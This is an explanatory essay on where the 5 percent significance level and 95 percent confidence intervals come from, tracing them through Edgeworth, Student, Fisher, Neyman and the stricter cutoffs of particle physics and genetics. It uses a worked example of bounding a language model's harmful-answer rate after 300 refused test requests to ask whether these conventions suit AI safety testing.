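# Where conventional numbers like 95 percent confidence come from and whether they suit AI risk

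## What do significance, confidence and power measure?

Scientists who report an experiment usually attach a number for how easily chance could have produced the result. By convention, they test hypotheses at a 5 percent level and state ranges for unknown quantities at 95 percent confidence. This practice is widespread. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* (Chén, Bodelet and colleagues, 2023) cites a text search of 385,393 biomedical articles from 1990 to 2015 that found about nine p-values (explained below) per article. Safety engineers adopted the 95 percent figure, and people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour now often use it too. Whether it suits that work depends on what the numbers measure, which a small example can show.

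Suppose a developer wants to know how often a language model will give harmful help, such as working instructions for an attack. Testers randomly draw 300 requests of the kind that worries the developer, and the model refuses every one. If we call a harmful answer a failure, the observed failure rate is zero. The true rate, p, is the share of all such requests that the model would answer harmfully, and it could still be above zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same warning in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some were reporting series of operations with no complications.

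### Testing a hypothesis

A statistical test starts from a tested hypothesis, a claim definite enough to predict how often each possible result would occur. Textbooks often call it the null hypothesis because it is usually a claim of zero effect, but it can specify an effect of any size, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Here, the tested hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, and "dangerous" means, for now, a true failure rate of 1 percent or more.

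If the failure rate is exactly 1 percent, each request has a 99 percent chance of passing without harm, and the chance that all 300 pass is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.049. This is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the tested hypothesis were true. The p in "p-value" is unrelated to the failure rate p. Zero failures is the safest possible result, so no other result counts as "at least as extreme". If the true rate were above 1 percent, the probability of zero failures would be even smaller.

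The significance level, or alpha, is the chance, fixed in advance, of rejecting the tested hypothesis when it is true. The testers set it at 5 percent, so with a p-value of 0.049 they reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives 299 as the number of clean prompts needed at this rate and level. With 298 clean prompts, the p-value would have been 0.05004, just above the cutoff. It is hard to believe that two prompts made the difference between a dangerous model and a safe one. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (2016), issued for the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein and Lazar warn against using a threshold this way, as the sole ground for a decision.

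*On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) describes two errors that testers can make, whatever cutoff they use. They can reject the tested hypothesis when it is true (a Type I error) or accept it when it is false (a Type II error). In the example, a Type I error clears a model that fails 1 percent of the time or more, and the significance level caps the chance of missing such a danger at 5 percent. A Type II error is a false alarm that holds back a safe model.

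The rate of false alarms depends on the test's power, which is the chance that it detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. Here the effect is safety, meaning a true rate some stated distance below 1 percent. If the testers clear a model only after a clean run, a model with a true rate of 0.01 percent will pass 97 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1 percent will pass 74 percent of the time. At 0.5 percent, half the rate that counts as dangerous, a model will pass only 22 percent of the time, so the testers will usually hold it back. Because power varies this much with the size of the effect, a figure for power means little unless that size is stated too.

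Many studies put the hypotheses the other way round and test the claim that nothing is wrong. Here, that claim could be that the failure rate is 0.1 percent or less. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, 26 percent of runs would have at least one failure in 300, so the testers need two failures to reject the hypothesis at the 5 percent level. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would produce two or more failures in 80 percent of runs. Greenland and colleagues describe 80 percent power with a 5 percent significance level as a common study design, so this test would not look careless. Yet the dangerous model would pass one time in five, compared with one time in twenty in the first version. The 5 percent now limits the chance of a false alarm, and the chance of missing a danger is 100 percent minus the power. As Greenland and colleagues note, a test with a 5 percent significance level and less than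 95 percent power favours the tested hypothesis, whichever one that is.

### Bounding the rate

The 1 percent in the first test was arbitrary. Testers can do without it by putting every possible failure rate through the same test and keeping those that survive. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate survives at 95 percent confidence if it gives the clean run more than a 5 percent chance, and the border lies where

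(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C,

with C the confidence level. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n).

For n = 300 and C = 0.95, the answer is 0.00994, or 0.99 percent. This is the upper confidence bound, a one-sided limit that the true rate is claimed not to exceed at a stated confidence level. The range of rates not ruled out, here zero to 0.99 percent, is a confidence interval. Some software splits the 5 percent between an upper and a lower end even when no failures have occurred. The same data then give an upper limit of 1.22 percent, so readers need to know whether a reported interval is one-sided or two-sided.

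A shortcut gives nearly the same number without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, or 1 percent for 300 requests. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Eypasch and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Like the exact formula, it assumes that each request has the same chance of failure and that the outcomes are independent. Test sets often violate independence. Kaur observes that benchmark prompts tend to come in groups of rewordings, so that 300 of them provide less information than 300 independent trials would.

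A confidence level is the share of intervals or bounds, over many repetitions of a procedure, that would contain the true value. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 percent and the testers repeat their test thousands of times, with 300 fresh requests each time. In about 4.9 percent of the runs they see no failures and report an upper bound of 0.99 percent, which is too low. In the rest they see at least one failure, which raises the bound to about 1.6 percent or higher, so it contains the true rate. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, they are never wrong, because even the lowest bound the procedure can produce is above 0.5 percent. The 95 percent is therefore the minimum share of correct bounds that the procedure guarantees, whatever the true rate is.

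### Why 95 percent confidence is not a 95 percent probability

The 95 percent describes the procedure before the data come in. The result does not give a 95 percent probability that the model fails less than 1 percent of the time, or that the model is safe. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) calls it the "fundamental confidence fallacy" to apply the procedure's probability to one particular interval after seeing the data. The paper's simplest counterexample uses two measurements of an unknown average. If the first is larger than the second, the procedure gives an interval that contains every number; otherwise, it gives an empty one. The procedure captures the true value exactly half the time, so it is a valid 50 percent confidence procedure. But anyone who sees which interval came out knows whether it contains the true value,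 because the first kind always does and the empty one never does.

Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, denied that the true value lies in any one computed interval with the stated probability. His answer, quoted by Morey and colleagues, was "obviously in the negative". His method was a rule for acting that would seldom be wrong in the long run. The statistician Arthur Bowley said at once that he was "not at all sure that the 'confidence' is not a 'confidence trick'", and complained that the method did not answer the question people have.

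Most users still read confidence intervals in the way Neyman ruled out. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians, and found misreadings in every group. In one of those studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95 percent interval. About 2 percent recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. Lytsy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questionnaires were faulty. Also, one of the six statements, which expressed "95% confidence" that the computed interval held the true average, is close to what many textbooks teach. Even allowing generously for these problems, a reader who sees "95 percent confidence" in a safety document will probably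 take it for a probability.

To get an actual probability of danger, the testers need something the 300 requests do not contain, namely how probable danger was beforehand. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The prior odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety before anyone sees the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds of danger after seeing the evidence:

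posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

For simplicity, suppose that the model is either dangerous, with a failure rate of 1 percent, or safe, with a rate of 0.1 percent. A clean run has a probability of 0.049 if the model is dangerous and 0.741 if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.049/0.741, or about 0.066, so a clean run cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of about 15. The final odds also depend on the odds the testers assigned before the test.

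| Probability of danger before the test | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability of danger after 300 clean requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.0007 | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.066 | 6% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.60 | 37% |

The p-value is 0.049 in every row. The last column also depends on what "safe" means. If a safe model fails 0.5 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.22, and prior odds of 1 to 1 give an 18 percent probability of danger. The popular reading is close to the truth in one special case, when a safe model never fails and the prior odds are 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio then equals the p-value, and the posterior probability of danger is 4.7 percent. But both assumptions come from outside the test.

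The same reasoning, known as Bayesian, works for the whole range of possible rates. A statistician starts from a prior distribution, a curve showing how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the data. The result is a credible interval, which does contain the true rate with 95 percent probability if one accepts the prior. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible gives an upper limit of 0.99 percent for the 300 clean requests, almost the same as the confidence bound. That agreement may be one reason people confuse credible and confidence intervals, but it depends on an odd prior, which puts half its weight on failure rates above 50 percent.

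*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much prior knowledge can change an upper limit. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the rate of such reactions. Doctors know that the old agent causes them in 0.15 percent of patients. If that is also the best guess for the new agent, with a 95 percent chance that its rate is no more than five times as high, the upper limit falls to 0.11 percent, about sixteen times lower. A pessimistic prior would raise the limit. When no failures have occurred, the data constrain the estimate so weakly that even priors meant to express ignorance give different limits.

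Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid about what they know, and they doubt that a high upper limit is always the cautious choice. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8 percent. Using the average of their posterior distribution put it at 5.3 percent, so the supposedly cautious input made the illness look less likely. An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate, and in the AI example neither 1 percent nor zero is a best guess at the model's failure rate.

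The confidence bound is still useful because it needs no prior. A developer and a sceptical regulator can agree on it even if they started with different views of how dangerous the model is.

### The rate and the confidence in it

The testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The 1 percent is an amount of risk, while the 95 percent is how reliable the method behind the claim is. The two are easy to confuse, especially when they look alike, as in the 95/95 criterion that some engineers use, which requires 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of outcomes stay within a limit.

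With the data fixed, testers can trade one number for the other. All of the following claims rest on the same 300 refusals:

| Confidence level | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 0.76% |
| 95% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 1.52% |
| 99.9% | 2.28% |

A developer who reports only the bound, or only the confidence level, has left out half of the claim. For small rates, the number of clean requests needed is roughly ln(1/(1 − C))/p, where C is the confidence level and p is the bound on the failure rate. With the bound at 1 percent, cutting the permitted chance of error tenfold, from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, raises the number from 299 to 528. Cutting the bound tenfold at 95 percent confidence takes about ten times as many requests, which makes rare dangers hard to test for. Because raising confidence requires far fewer extra requests, the amount of testing is a weak reason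 for stopping at 95 percent.

Someone has to choose both the 1 percent failure rate and the 95 percent confidence level, because nothing in the formula (1 − p)ⁿ singles them out. Over a million such requests, a 1 percent failure rate could mean 10,000 harmful answers, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers enable. The choice of confidence level also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between the two kinds of error to an old problem of Laplace's, how many judges' votes a court should require to convict. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous released criminals are. They wrote that theory could show how to control the risks of error, but the decision about where to strike the balance "must be left to the investigator".

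## Where did 5 percent and 95 percent come from?

Most histories trace the 5 percent level to the British statistician Ronald Fisher, who recommended it in a 1925 handbook for experimenters. By then scientists had been using cutoffs close to it for some years, expressed in units that are now uncommon.

The earliest tests did not need a cutoff. In 1710 John Arbuthnot noticed that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 consecutive years. *On the use of receiver operating characteristic curve analysis* recounts that the chance of such a run would be about 2 in 10²⁵ if either sex were equally likely to lead in any year. That is small enough to reject coincidence without a formal rule. Less lopsided data called for judgement, and Chén and colleagues describe nineteenth-century testing as informal, with no rejection level fixed beforehand.

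### From probable errors to 5 percent

Astronomers and surveyors of that century stated the precision of a measurement by its probable error, the deviation that half of all cases exceed. The usual measure of spread today is the standard deviation. For quantities that follow the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes many measurements, one probable error is 0.67449 standard deviations. Fisher's handbook tabulates the heights of 1,164 men, with an average of 68.6 inches and a standard deviation of about 2.7 inches. The probable error is therefore about 1.8 inches, so roughly half the men were within that distance of the average.

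Scientists judged whether a difference was real by counting how many probable errors it spanned. The probability that chance alone produces a deviation of more than one probable error is 50 percent. For more than two it is 18 percent, for more than three 4.3 percent, and for more than four 0.7 percent. For several decades, scientists differed on how large a deviation had to be before they stopped attributing it to chance.

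The economist Francis Edgeworth set out a formal test in 1885, with examples that included wasp nests and attendance at club dinners. His cutoff was two moduli, where a modulus is the standard deviation times the square root of two. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI* points out that this corresponds to a significance level of about 0.5 percent, ten times stricter than 5 percent. But Edgeworth also thought smaller differences were worth noticing as weaker evidence. The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler, quoted in Kafadar's *P-Values* (2019), found that Edgeworth also used 1 percent, 3.25 percent and 7 percent.

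Karl Pearson introduced the chi-square test in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable* (1900). The test measures how far a set of counts departs from the counts that a hypothesis predicts. Pearson described a result with a p-value of 0.1 as not very improbable, and one with a p-value of 0.01 as very improbable. Five percent falls between the two, but he set no cutoff.

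A threshold near 5 percent appeared in 1908 in *The Probable Error of a Mean*, by William Gosset, a Guinness brewer who published as "Student". Gosset had to draw conclusions from a handful of experiments, and he worked out how far the normal curve misleads when samples are that small. He remarked in passing, as if his readers already knew this, that odds of 50 to 1 correspond to three probable errors and that "for most purposes it would be considered significant". His odds count errors in one direction only, and the exact figure is about 45 to 1. If errors in both directions count, as in most later uses of the 5 percent level, the odds fall to 22 to 1.

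Two years later the agricultural scientist T. B. Wood and the astronomer F. J. M. Stratton brought the astronomers' methods to farming. In *The Interpretation of Experimental Results* (1910), they took 30 to 1 as the lowest odds that gave practical certainty of a real difference, which means about 3.2 probable errors. They found that the weight gain of a single animal on a fattening ration had a probable error of about 14 percent. These two figures imply that an observed difference of 10 percent between two rations passes the test only if each ration is fed to about 40 animals. Edgeworth's stricter cutoff would have required about 70.

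The table puts these cutoffs on one scale. Its last column gives the probability that chance produces a larger deviation, in either direction.

| Source | Cutoff as stated | In standard deviations | Probability of exceeding it by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth, 1885 | 2 moduli | 2.83 | 0.5% |
| Student, 1908 | 3 probable errors | 2.02 | 4.3% |
| Wood and Stratton, 1910 | odds of 30 to 1 | 2.14 | 3.2% |
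| Fisher, 1925 | 2 standard deviations | 2.00 | 4.55% |
| Fisher, 1925 | 1 in 20 | 1.96 | 5% |

The psychologists Michael Cowles and Caroline Davis argue in *On the Origins of the .05 Level of Statistical Significance* (1982) that the 5 percent level is the old rule of three probable errors, restated in standard deviations. One probable error is 0.67449 standard deviations, so three are 2.02, which is close enough to two for practical work. A normally distributed quantity falls more than two standard deviations from its mean 4.55 percent of the time, which rounds up to 5 percent. Getting exactly 5 percent requires a cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations instead of 2.

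Fisher made the same conversion in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), where he wrote that, as a test of significance, three times the probable error is "effectively equivalent" to twice the standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate, such as an average, over repeated samples). He may well have known Wood and Stratton's paper too, since Stratton had taught him at Cambridge.

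### What Fisher recommended

In the handbook, Fisher notes that a probability of 1 in 20 corresponds to a deviation of "1.96 or nearly 2" standard deviations, and says it is convenient to use this as the limit for judging a deviation significant. Someone who uses two standard deviations, he writes, will be led to "follow up a negative result only once in 22 trials", so a significant result is a reason to look further. Fisher adds that small effects will still go unnoticed if the data are too few, and that relaxing the standard would not solve this problem.

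Elsewhere in the book, Fisher is less strict about the cutoff. In a passage on the chi-square test, reprinted in *In Defense of R. A. Fisher* (Jones, 2010), he writes that p-values between 0.1 and 0.9 give no reason to suspect the tested hypothesis, while those below 0.02 strongly indicate that it fails. He adds that we "shall not often be astray" if we draw "a conventional line at .05".

Fisher (1926) gave his fullest explanation a year later in *The arrangement of field experiments*, an article for agricultural readers. He was then working at Rothamsted, an English station that tested fertilisers and crop varieties. He imagines an acre that yields 10 percent more after manuring. The evidence would be on the verge of significance if twenty years of growing the same acres without manure had never produced so large a difference. Either the manure works or a coincidence has occurred that happens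 at most once in twenty trials. He writes that readers who want longer odds may use 1 in 50 or 1 in 100, but he prefers "a low standard of significance at the 5 per cent point" and ignores every result below it. He regards a fact as established only when a well-designed experiment rarely fails to reach that level.

A single result at 5 percent justifies testing a treatment again, while establishing a fact takes an experiment that succeeds nearly every time. The first standard can be lenient because the second is strict. Suppose a station tests 100 worthless fertilisers. About five will pass the first trial by luck, but the chance that any particular one passes two independent trials is 1 in 400. Retesting a lucky fertiliser takes up some plots and a season's work, whereas a good one that the station wrongly discards may never get another trial, so it makes sense to accept some false leads.

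The second standard is hard to meet. Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth (2017), in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, calculate that if two studies of a real effect each have 80 percent power, both will be significant only 64 percent of the time, and only one will be significant 32 percent of the time. An experiment that "rarely fails" needs much more than 80 percent power, which is why Rothamsted worked hard on precision. Rothamsted (1929), the station's report for that year, explains that with a standard error of 5 percent, researchers must ignore all but obvious differences in yield, whereas with a standard error of 2 percent they can detect much smaller ones. It also calls the rejection of insignificant differences "only a preliminary" to interpreting the results.

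Student had put most agricultural experiments among those that "cannot easily be repeated very often". A field trial usually takes a growing season, and the next year's weather may change the result. Repeating a trial was therefore easy only by comparison, and it mattered more that a false lead did little harm while it lasted. The argument for a lenient screen loses its force when there will be no second trial, or when people act irreversibly on the first result.

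Fisher came to object to using a single level for all work. In 1929 he called 5 percent "arbitrary, but convenient", and said that an investigator who uses it does not accept being deceived once in every twenty experiments, because the test only indicates which results to ignore. In *The Design of Experiments*, as quoted by Amrhein and colleagues, he wrote that "no isolated experiment, however significant in itself" can demonstrate a natural phenomenon. In his last book on the subject, *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference* (1956), he wrote that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" which he applies from year to year in all circumstances. According to *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value*, a 2024 review, Fisher held that any threshold should vary with what people already know about the question. By the 1950s he was also arguing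 against Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose fixed error rates he thought suitable for deciding whether to accept a supplier's goods but not for science. That dispute may partly explain his change of emphasis, though he had already made similar remarks in 1926 and 1929.

### Did the tables decide it?

Some writers think the printed tables in Fisher's book played a large part in establishing 5 percent and 95 percent. Di Leo and Sardanelli (2020) write in *Statistical significance* that Fisher shortened Karl Pearson's long tables to save space, and probably also for copyright reasons, since the two men were on bad terms. They say the few p-values he kept then became more important than the rest.

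The part about copyright is well supported. Pearson's group had published a chi-square table by the actuary William Palin Elderton, which gave the p-value to six decimal places for each whole-number value of chi-square up to 30. Pearson guarded such tables closely, and in 1914 he wrote that he had stopped an American reprint by threatening to keep the book containing it out of other countries. Fisher says in his handbook that he had not reprinted Elderton's table "owing to copyright restrictions". Instead, he made a new table by choosing thirteen p-values from 0.99 to 0.01 and listing the chi-square value for each.

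Readers could look up a result's p-value in Elderton's table, but Fisher's showed them only which two printed p-values the result fell between. In one of Fisher's examples, on inherited traits in *Primula* plants, chi-square was 10.87, and he reported that p was between 0.01 and 0.02. The exact value is 0.012. Most users had no easy way to find exact values without a computer, so they reported that p was below one of the printed levels. Scientists still write "p < 0.05", although any laptop can now calculate the exact value.

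But copyright explains only why Fisher needed a new table. He justified its layout by saying that in practice we want to know only whether a result is open to suspicion, not the exact value of p. The table's thirteen columns gave 5 percent no more prominence than 10, 2 or 1, but Fisher favoured it in his text, following a rule older than the table. The tables probably did more to keep a few round levels in use than to select one of them. Kafadar quotes Stigler, who similarly called the layout "a brilliant stroke of simplification" that opened statistics to ordinary research workers. Stigler blames Fisher's successors for the abuses.

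### From 5 percent to 95 percent

A 5 percent test is easily turned into a 95 percent interval, and Fisher nearly did this in 1925. Using the heights of 1,164 men, he calculated limits two standard errors either side of the average, at 68.48 and 68.80 inches. He wrote that the sample differed significantly from any population whose average lay outside these limits, and "it is therefore likely" that the true average lay between them.

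Neyman turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. He set it out in the appendix to a 1934 paper on sample surveys, *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, and gave the full theory in 1937. His intervals contain every value that a test does not reject, like the range of failure rates that the 300 clean requests did not rule out. A 5 percent test wrongly rejects the true value in 5 percent of repetitions, so the interval contains it in the other 95 percent. A 1 percent test gives 99 percent intervals, and the theory works for any level.

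He did not accept Fisher's "likely", since he took the 95 percent to describe the method and not any one interval. Utah State University's *Confidence Intervals* suggests he chose the word "confidence" to keep "probability" out of the name.

Since the theory left the level open, users turned to the levels already used for tests. In 1934 Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published charts for reading off confidence limits on a proportion, which is what an AI developer needs to bound a failure rate. They drew the charts for 95 and 99 percent, the counterparts of the 5 and 1 percent tests. The 95 percent figure therefore has no separate justification, and any weakness in the case for 5 percent applies to it too.

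### How the numbers became a default

Fisher's handbook took the new methods to experimenters in many disciplines (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2019, *Before p < 0.05 to Beyond p < 0.05*). Science News' *How the strange idea of ‘statistical significance’ was born* reports the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's account of what happened to them in psychology. Between 1940 and 1955, psychologists who wanted to prove the practical value of their field looked for an objective way to tell real findings from chance. Fisher had offered one theory of testing, and Neyman and Pearson had offered a rival one. Textbook writers merged the two into a single procedure without telling students that Fisher disagreed with Neyman and Pearson.

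The merged procedure kept Fisher's 5 percent and used it to make the final yes-or-no decision that Neyman and Pearson had in mind. It largely dropped Fisher's demand for repeated success and Neyman and Pearson's instruction to weigh the two kinds of error against each other. Psychology journals began to accept only papers with significant results, which gave authors a strong motive to get their p-values below 0.05 by whatever means. When Geoffrey Loftus edited *Memory & Cognition* from 1993 to 1997, he asked authors for plain averages and graphs instead of significance tests, but most carried on as before.

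Software made the default even easier to accept. In R, a free statistical language, the standard functions for comparing averages and estimating a proportion return a 95 percent interval unless the user asks for another level. A tester who enters zero failures in 300 requests will get a 95 percent interval without having chosen that level.

The convention has since survived much criticism. The share of biomedical abstracts that report a p-value rose from 7.3 percent in 1990 to 15.6 percent in 2014. The American Statistical Association warned about p-values in 2016, and Matthews (2026), who reviewed the warning's effects after a year, recalls wide media coverage but no obvious sign of impact. Neugut and Fojo (2024), in *The statistical significance revolution*, report that oncology has long relied on the 0.05 criterion, and they want researchers to rely more on the 95 percent confidence interval.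 This would be an improvement, because an interval shows how large an effect might be. But the cutoff would remain, since checking whether a 95 percent interval includes zero is usually equivalent to running the 5 percent test.

### Is an old custom a justified one?

Historians and statisticians still disagree over whether 5 percent was an arbitrary choice. In 1976, the statistician William Cochran wrote that he knew of no comment on the choice earlier than Fisher's 1926 article, and he thought Fisher sounded rather casual about it, with words like "convenient" and "prefers". Cowles and Davis reply that Fisher was restating a convention that had been taking shape since the turn of the century. *Further thoughts on P* concludes that the figure was chosen "arbitrarily, but with a reason".

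Cowles and Davis have the better case on the history. Student treated three probable errors as common practice in 1908, and Fisher himself equated that rule with his own. But the custom was looser than readers might infer from their argument, since Edgeworth's formal cutoff was about ten times as strict and Pearson used no formal cutoff. Cochran's point also holds, because a number can be both inherited and casually chosen. Three probable errors became the rule largely because three is a round number that gave acceptable odds. Four is just as round, and choosing it would have given us a significance level of 0.7 percent and, presumably, 99 percent confidence intervals.

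Fisher thought custom was a weak reason to use the probable error. "The common use of the probable error is its only recommendation", he wrote, and he told his readers to use standard errors instead. But he kept the cutoff that had become customary with the probable error.

A better defence is that researchers need some fixed line, whatever its origin. Di Leo and Sardanelli point out that regulators must either license a drug or refuse it, and they fear that without a threshold, people would present any difference as important. Kafadar, who thinks the 0.05 threshold arbitrary, also worries about a "Wild West" if researchers abandon all thresholds. Fixing a level in advance does stop researchers from choosing a flattering one after seeing the data, but 1 percent or 10 percent would do that equally well. The choice of level matters, unlike the choice of which side of the road a country drives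 on, because moving the line changes how many false positives and false negatives occur.

Fisher had better reasons for leniency than custom, but they depended on his circumstances. Two letter-writers to *American Scientist* objected that farm experiments are no model for decisions about patients. Jones, one of Fisher's last undergraduate students, called them "downright wrong" because Fisher's techniques apply in almost every field. Jones is right about the techniques, since a chi-square test works the same way on patients as on primulas. But the harm from a false result is different, and researchers can't count on repeating the trial the next year.

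An AI developer deciding whether to release a model is in some ways closer to Neyman and Pearson's buyer of goods than to Fisher's scientist, because the decision is yes or no and people will act on it. The 5 percent may also limit a different error. At Rothamsted, it was the chance of giving a useless fertiliser another trial, whereas in the test with 300 clean requests it is the chance of clearing a dangerous model, which the public may then use without any further testing.

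## Why do some sciences use stricter or looser cutoffs?

Particle physicists and geneticists require p-values far below 5 percent before they announce a finding. Psychologists mostly keep the 5 percent level and pair it with a looser limit on the chance of missing a real effect. Each field has given reasons for its number, and some of those reasons come closer than Fisher's to justifying that specific number.

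### Five standard deviations in particle physics

Physicists find new particles by smashing known ones together and plotting the masses of what comes out. A new particle shows up as a bump on a smooth background. By convention, physicists claim a discovery only if the bump is at least five standard deviations (5σ) above the expected background. At any given mass, chance alone produces a bump that large about once in 3.5 million tries.

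*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the argument for this rule to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. Many newly claimed particles had failed to reappear, and Rosenfeld attributed this to chance. He estimated that his colleagues' data gave at least 100,000 opportunities a year for a bump to appear. Chance produces a 4σ bump in about one of every 32,000 opportunities, so physicists should expect about three false ones a year, and more than a hundred at 3σ. He advised theorists to wait for nearly 5σ, and told experimenters that anything smaller was only a reason to repeat the experiment.

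The more places physicists search, the more likely they are to find a striking bump produced by chance, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. A colleague of the Nobel laureate Luis Alvarez wrote a program that hid an experimenter's real plot among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first experimenter to try it picked out two simulated plots as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

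Rosenfeld's reasoning yields roughly his number. Suppose physicists accept a 5 percent chance of one or more false bumps in a year. Dividing 0.05 by 100,000 gives a level of 5×10⁻⁷ per bump, or 4.9σ. Even a large error in the estimate of 100,000 would have little effect, since ten times as many bumps would raise the cutoff only to 5.3σ. But this calculation corrects for everything the field looked at in 1968, and physicists now apply the same 5σ to searches of every size.

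Physicists can also calculate the correction for a single search. When the ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson, its signal was 5.9σ at the mass where it appeared, and 5.1σ after allowing for all the masses searched. But the 5σ rule conventionally applies to the uncorrected figure. According to Grosso and colleagues, a bump that just passes may fall to only 3σ or 4σ after correction.

Past mistakes are another reason for caution. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a signal that two experiments saw at the same mass, at 3.9σ and 3.4σ, but that vanished with more data. In 2003, four experiments reported a particle made of five quarks, the Θ⁺ pentaquark, at 4σ to 5σ, and six more soon supported the claim. Studies with much more data then found nothing, and physicists concluded that the particle does not exist (Junk and Lyons, *Reproducibility and Replication of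 Experimental Particle Physics Results*, 2020).

The 5σ rule would have stopped most of those claims, but it has failed too. *Are there S=-2 Pentaquarks?* describes an experiment in the late 1960s that found an odd shape in the peak of a known particle, at 6σ. Five other experiments saw something similar, and it took more than four years to refute them all. A 6σ error is unlikely to be due to chance. If physicists misjudge their equipment or their background, the calculated p-value is wrong, and a stricter cutoff helps only by leaving a margin for that error. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, points out that where such uncertainties dominate, underestimating them by a factor of two turns a true 2.5σ into an apparent 5σ, which makes the p-value about 20,000 times too small. He also suggests checking whether 5σ claims fail less often than 4σ ones.

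The cutoff also depends on how much harm a mistake or a delay would do. A false discovery in physics can lead a whole field to study a statistical fluctuation, while a delay does little harm because the laws of physics won't change in the meantime. Junk and Lyons contrast this with drug trials, where delays harm patients. Physicists require only 95 percent confidence to rule out a particle, because they expect someone to find it later if they are wrong. If a developer wrongly rules out a dangerous ability in an AI system, the mistake may do much more harm before anyone corrects it.

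Lyons thinks 5σ is far too crude a cutoff to use for every claim. He suggests 3σ for a process that established theory already predicts, 5σ for the Higgs boson, 7σ for a pentaquark and more than 8σ for neutrinos that travel faster than light. He also shows that results with about the same σ can support opposite conclusions. Suppose physicists expect 1 event from background alone, or 10 in total if a new particle exists. If they see 10, the result is 5.2σ and the data favour the particle by more than a million to one. If the experiment runs ten times as long, the two predictions become 10 and 100. Seeing 31 events would then be a 5.3σ result, but the data would favour background alone by about 100 million to one.

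Other physicists doubt that their colleagues follow the rule as strictly as people say. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, writes of "the mythology of 5σ" and believes that experienced physicists informally weigh prior plausibility and the consequences of error. Cowan (2013), in *Statistics for Searches at the LHC*, thinks that chance stops being a serious explanation nearer 3σ, once physicists have corrected for the look-elsewhere effect. Grosso and colleagues now propose separate thresholds after that correction: 5σ for new physics, 3.5σ for effects that theory predicts, and 3σ for broad screening, with any findings then tested on new data.

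### A million tests in genetics

Geneticists also have a look-elsewhere problem, but they can count more exactly how many places they look. A genome-wide association study checks about a million places where people's DNA commonly varies, looking for variants associated with a disease. Even if none were, testing each at 5 percent would produce about 50,000 false positives.

Genome-wide association studies usually use a cutoff of 5×10⁻⁸. Risch and Merikangas (1996) proposed it in *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases*, before such studies were practical. They assumed 100,000 genes, with five variable sites per gene and two forms of each site, for a total of a million tests. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives 5×10⁻⁸, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole study to about 5 percent. They wanted to match an older method that traced diseases through families using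 some 500 genetic markers. That method's cutoff of about 1 in 10,000 per marker also left a 95 percent chance of no false positives.

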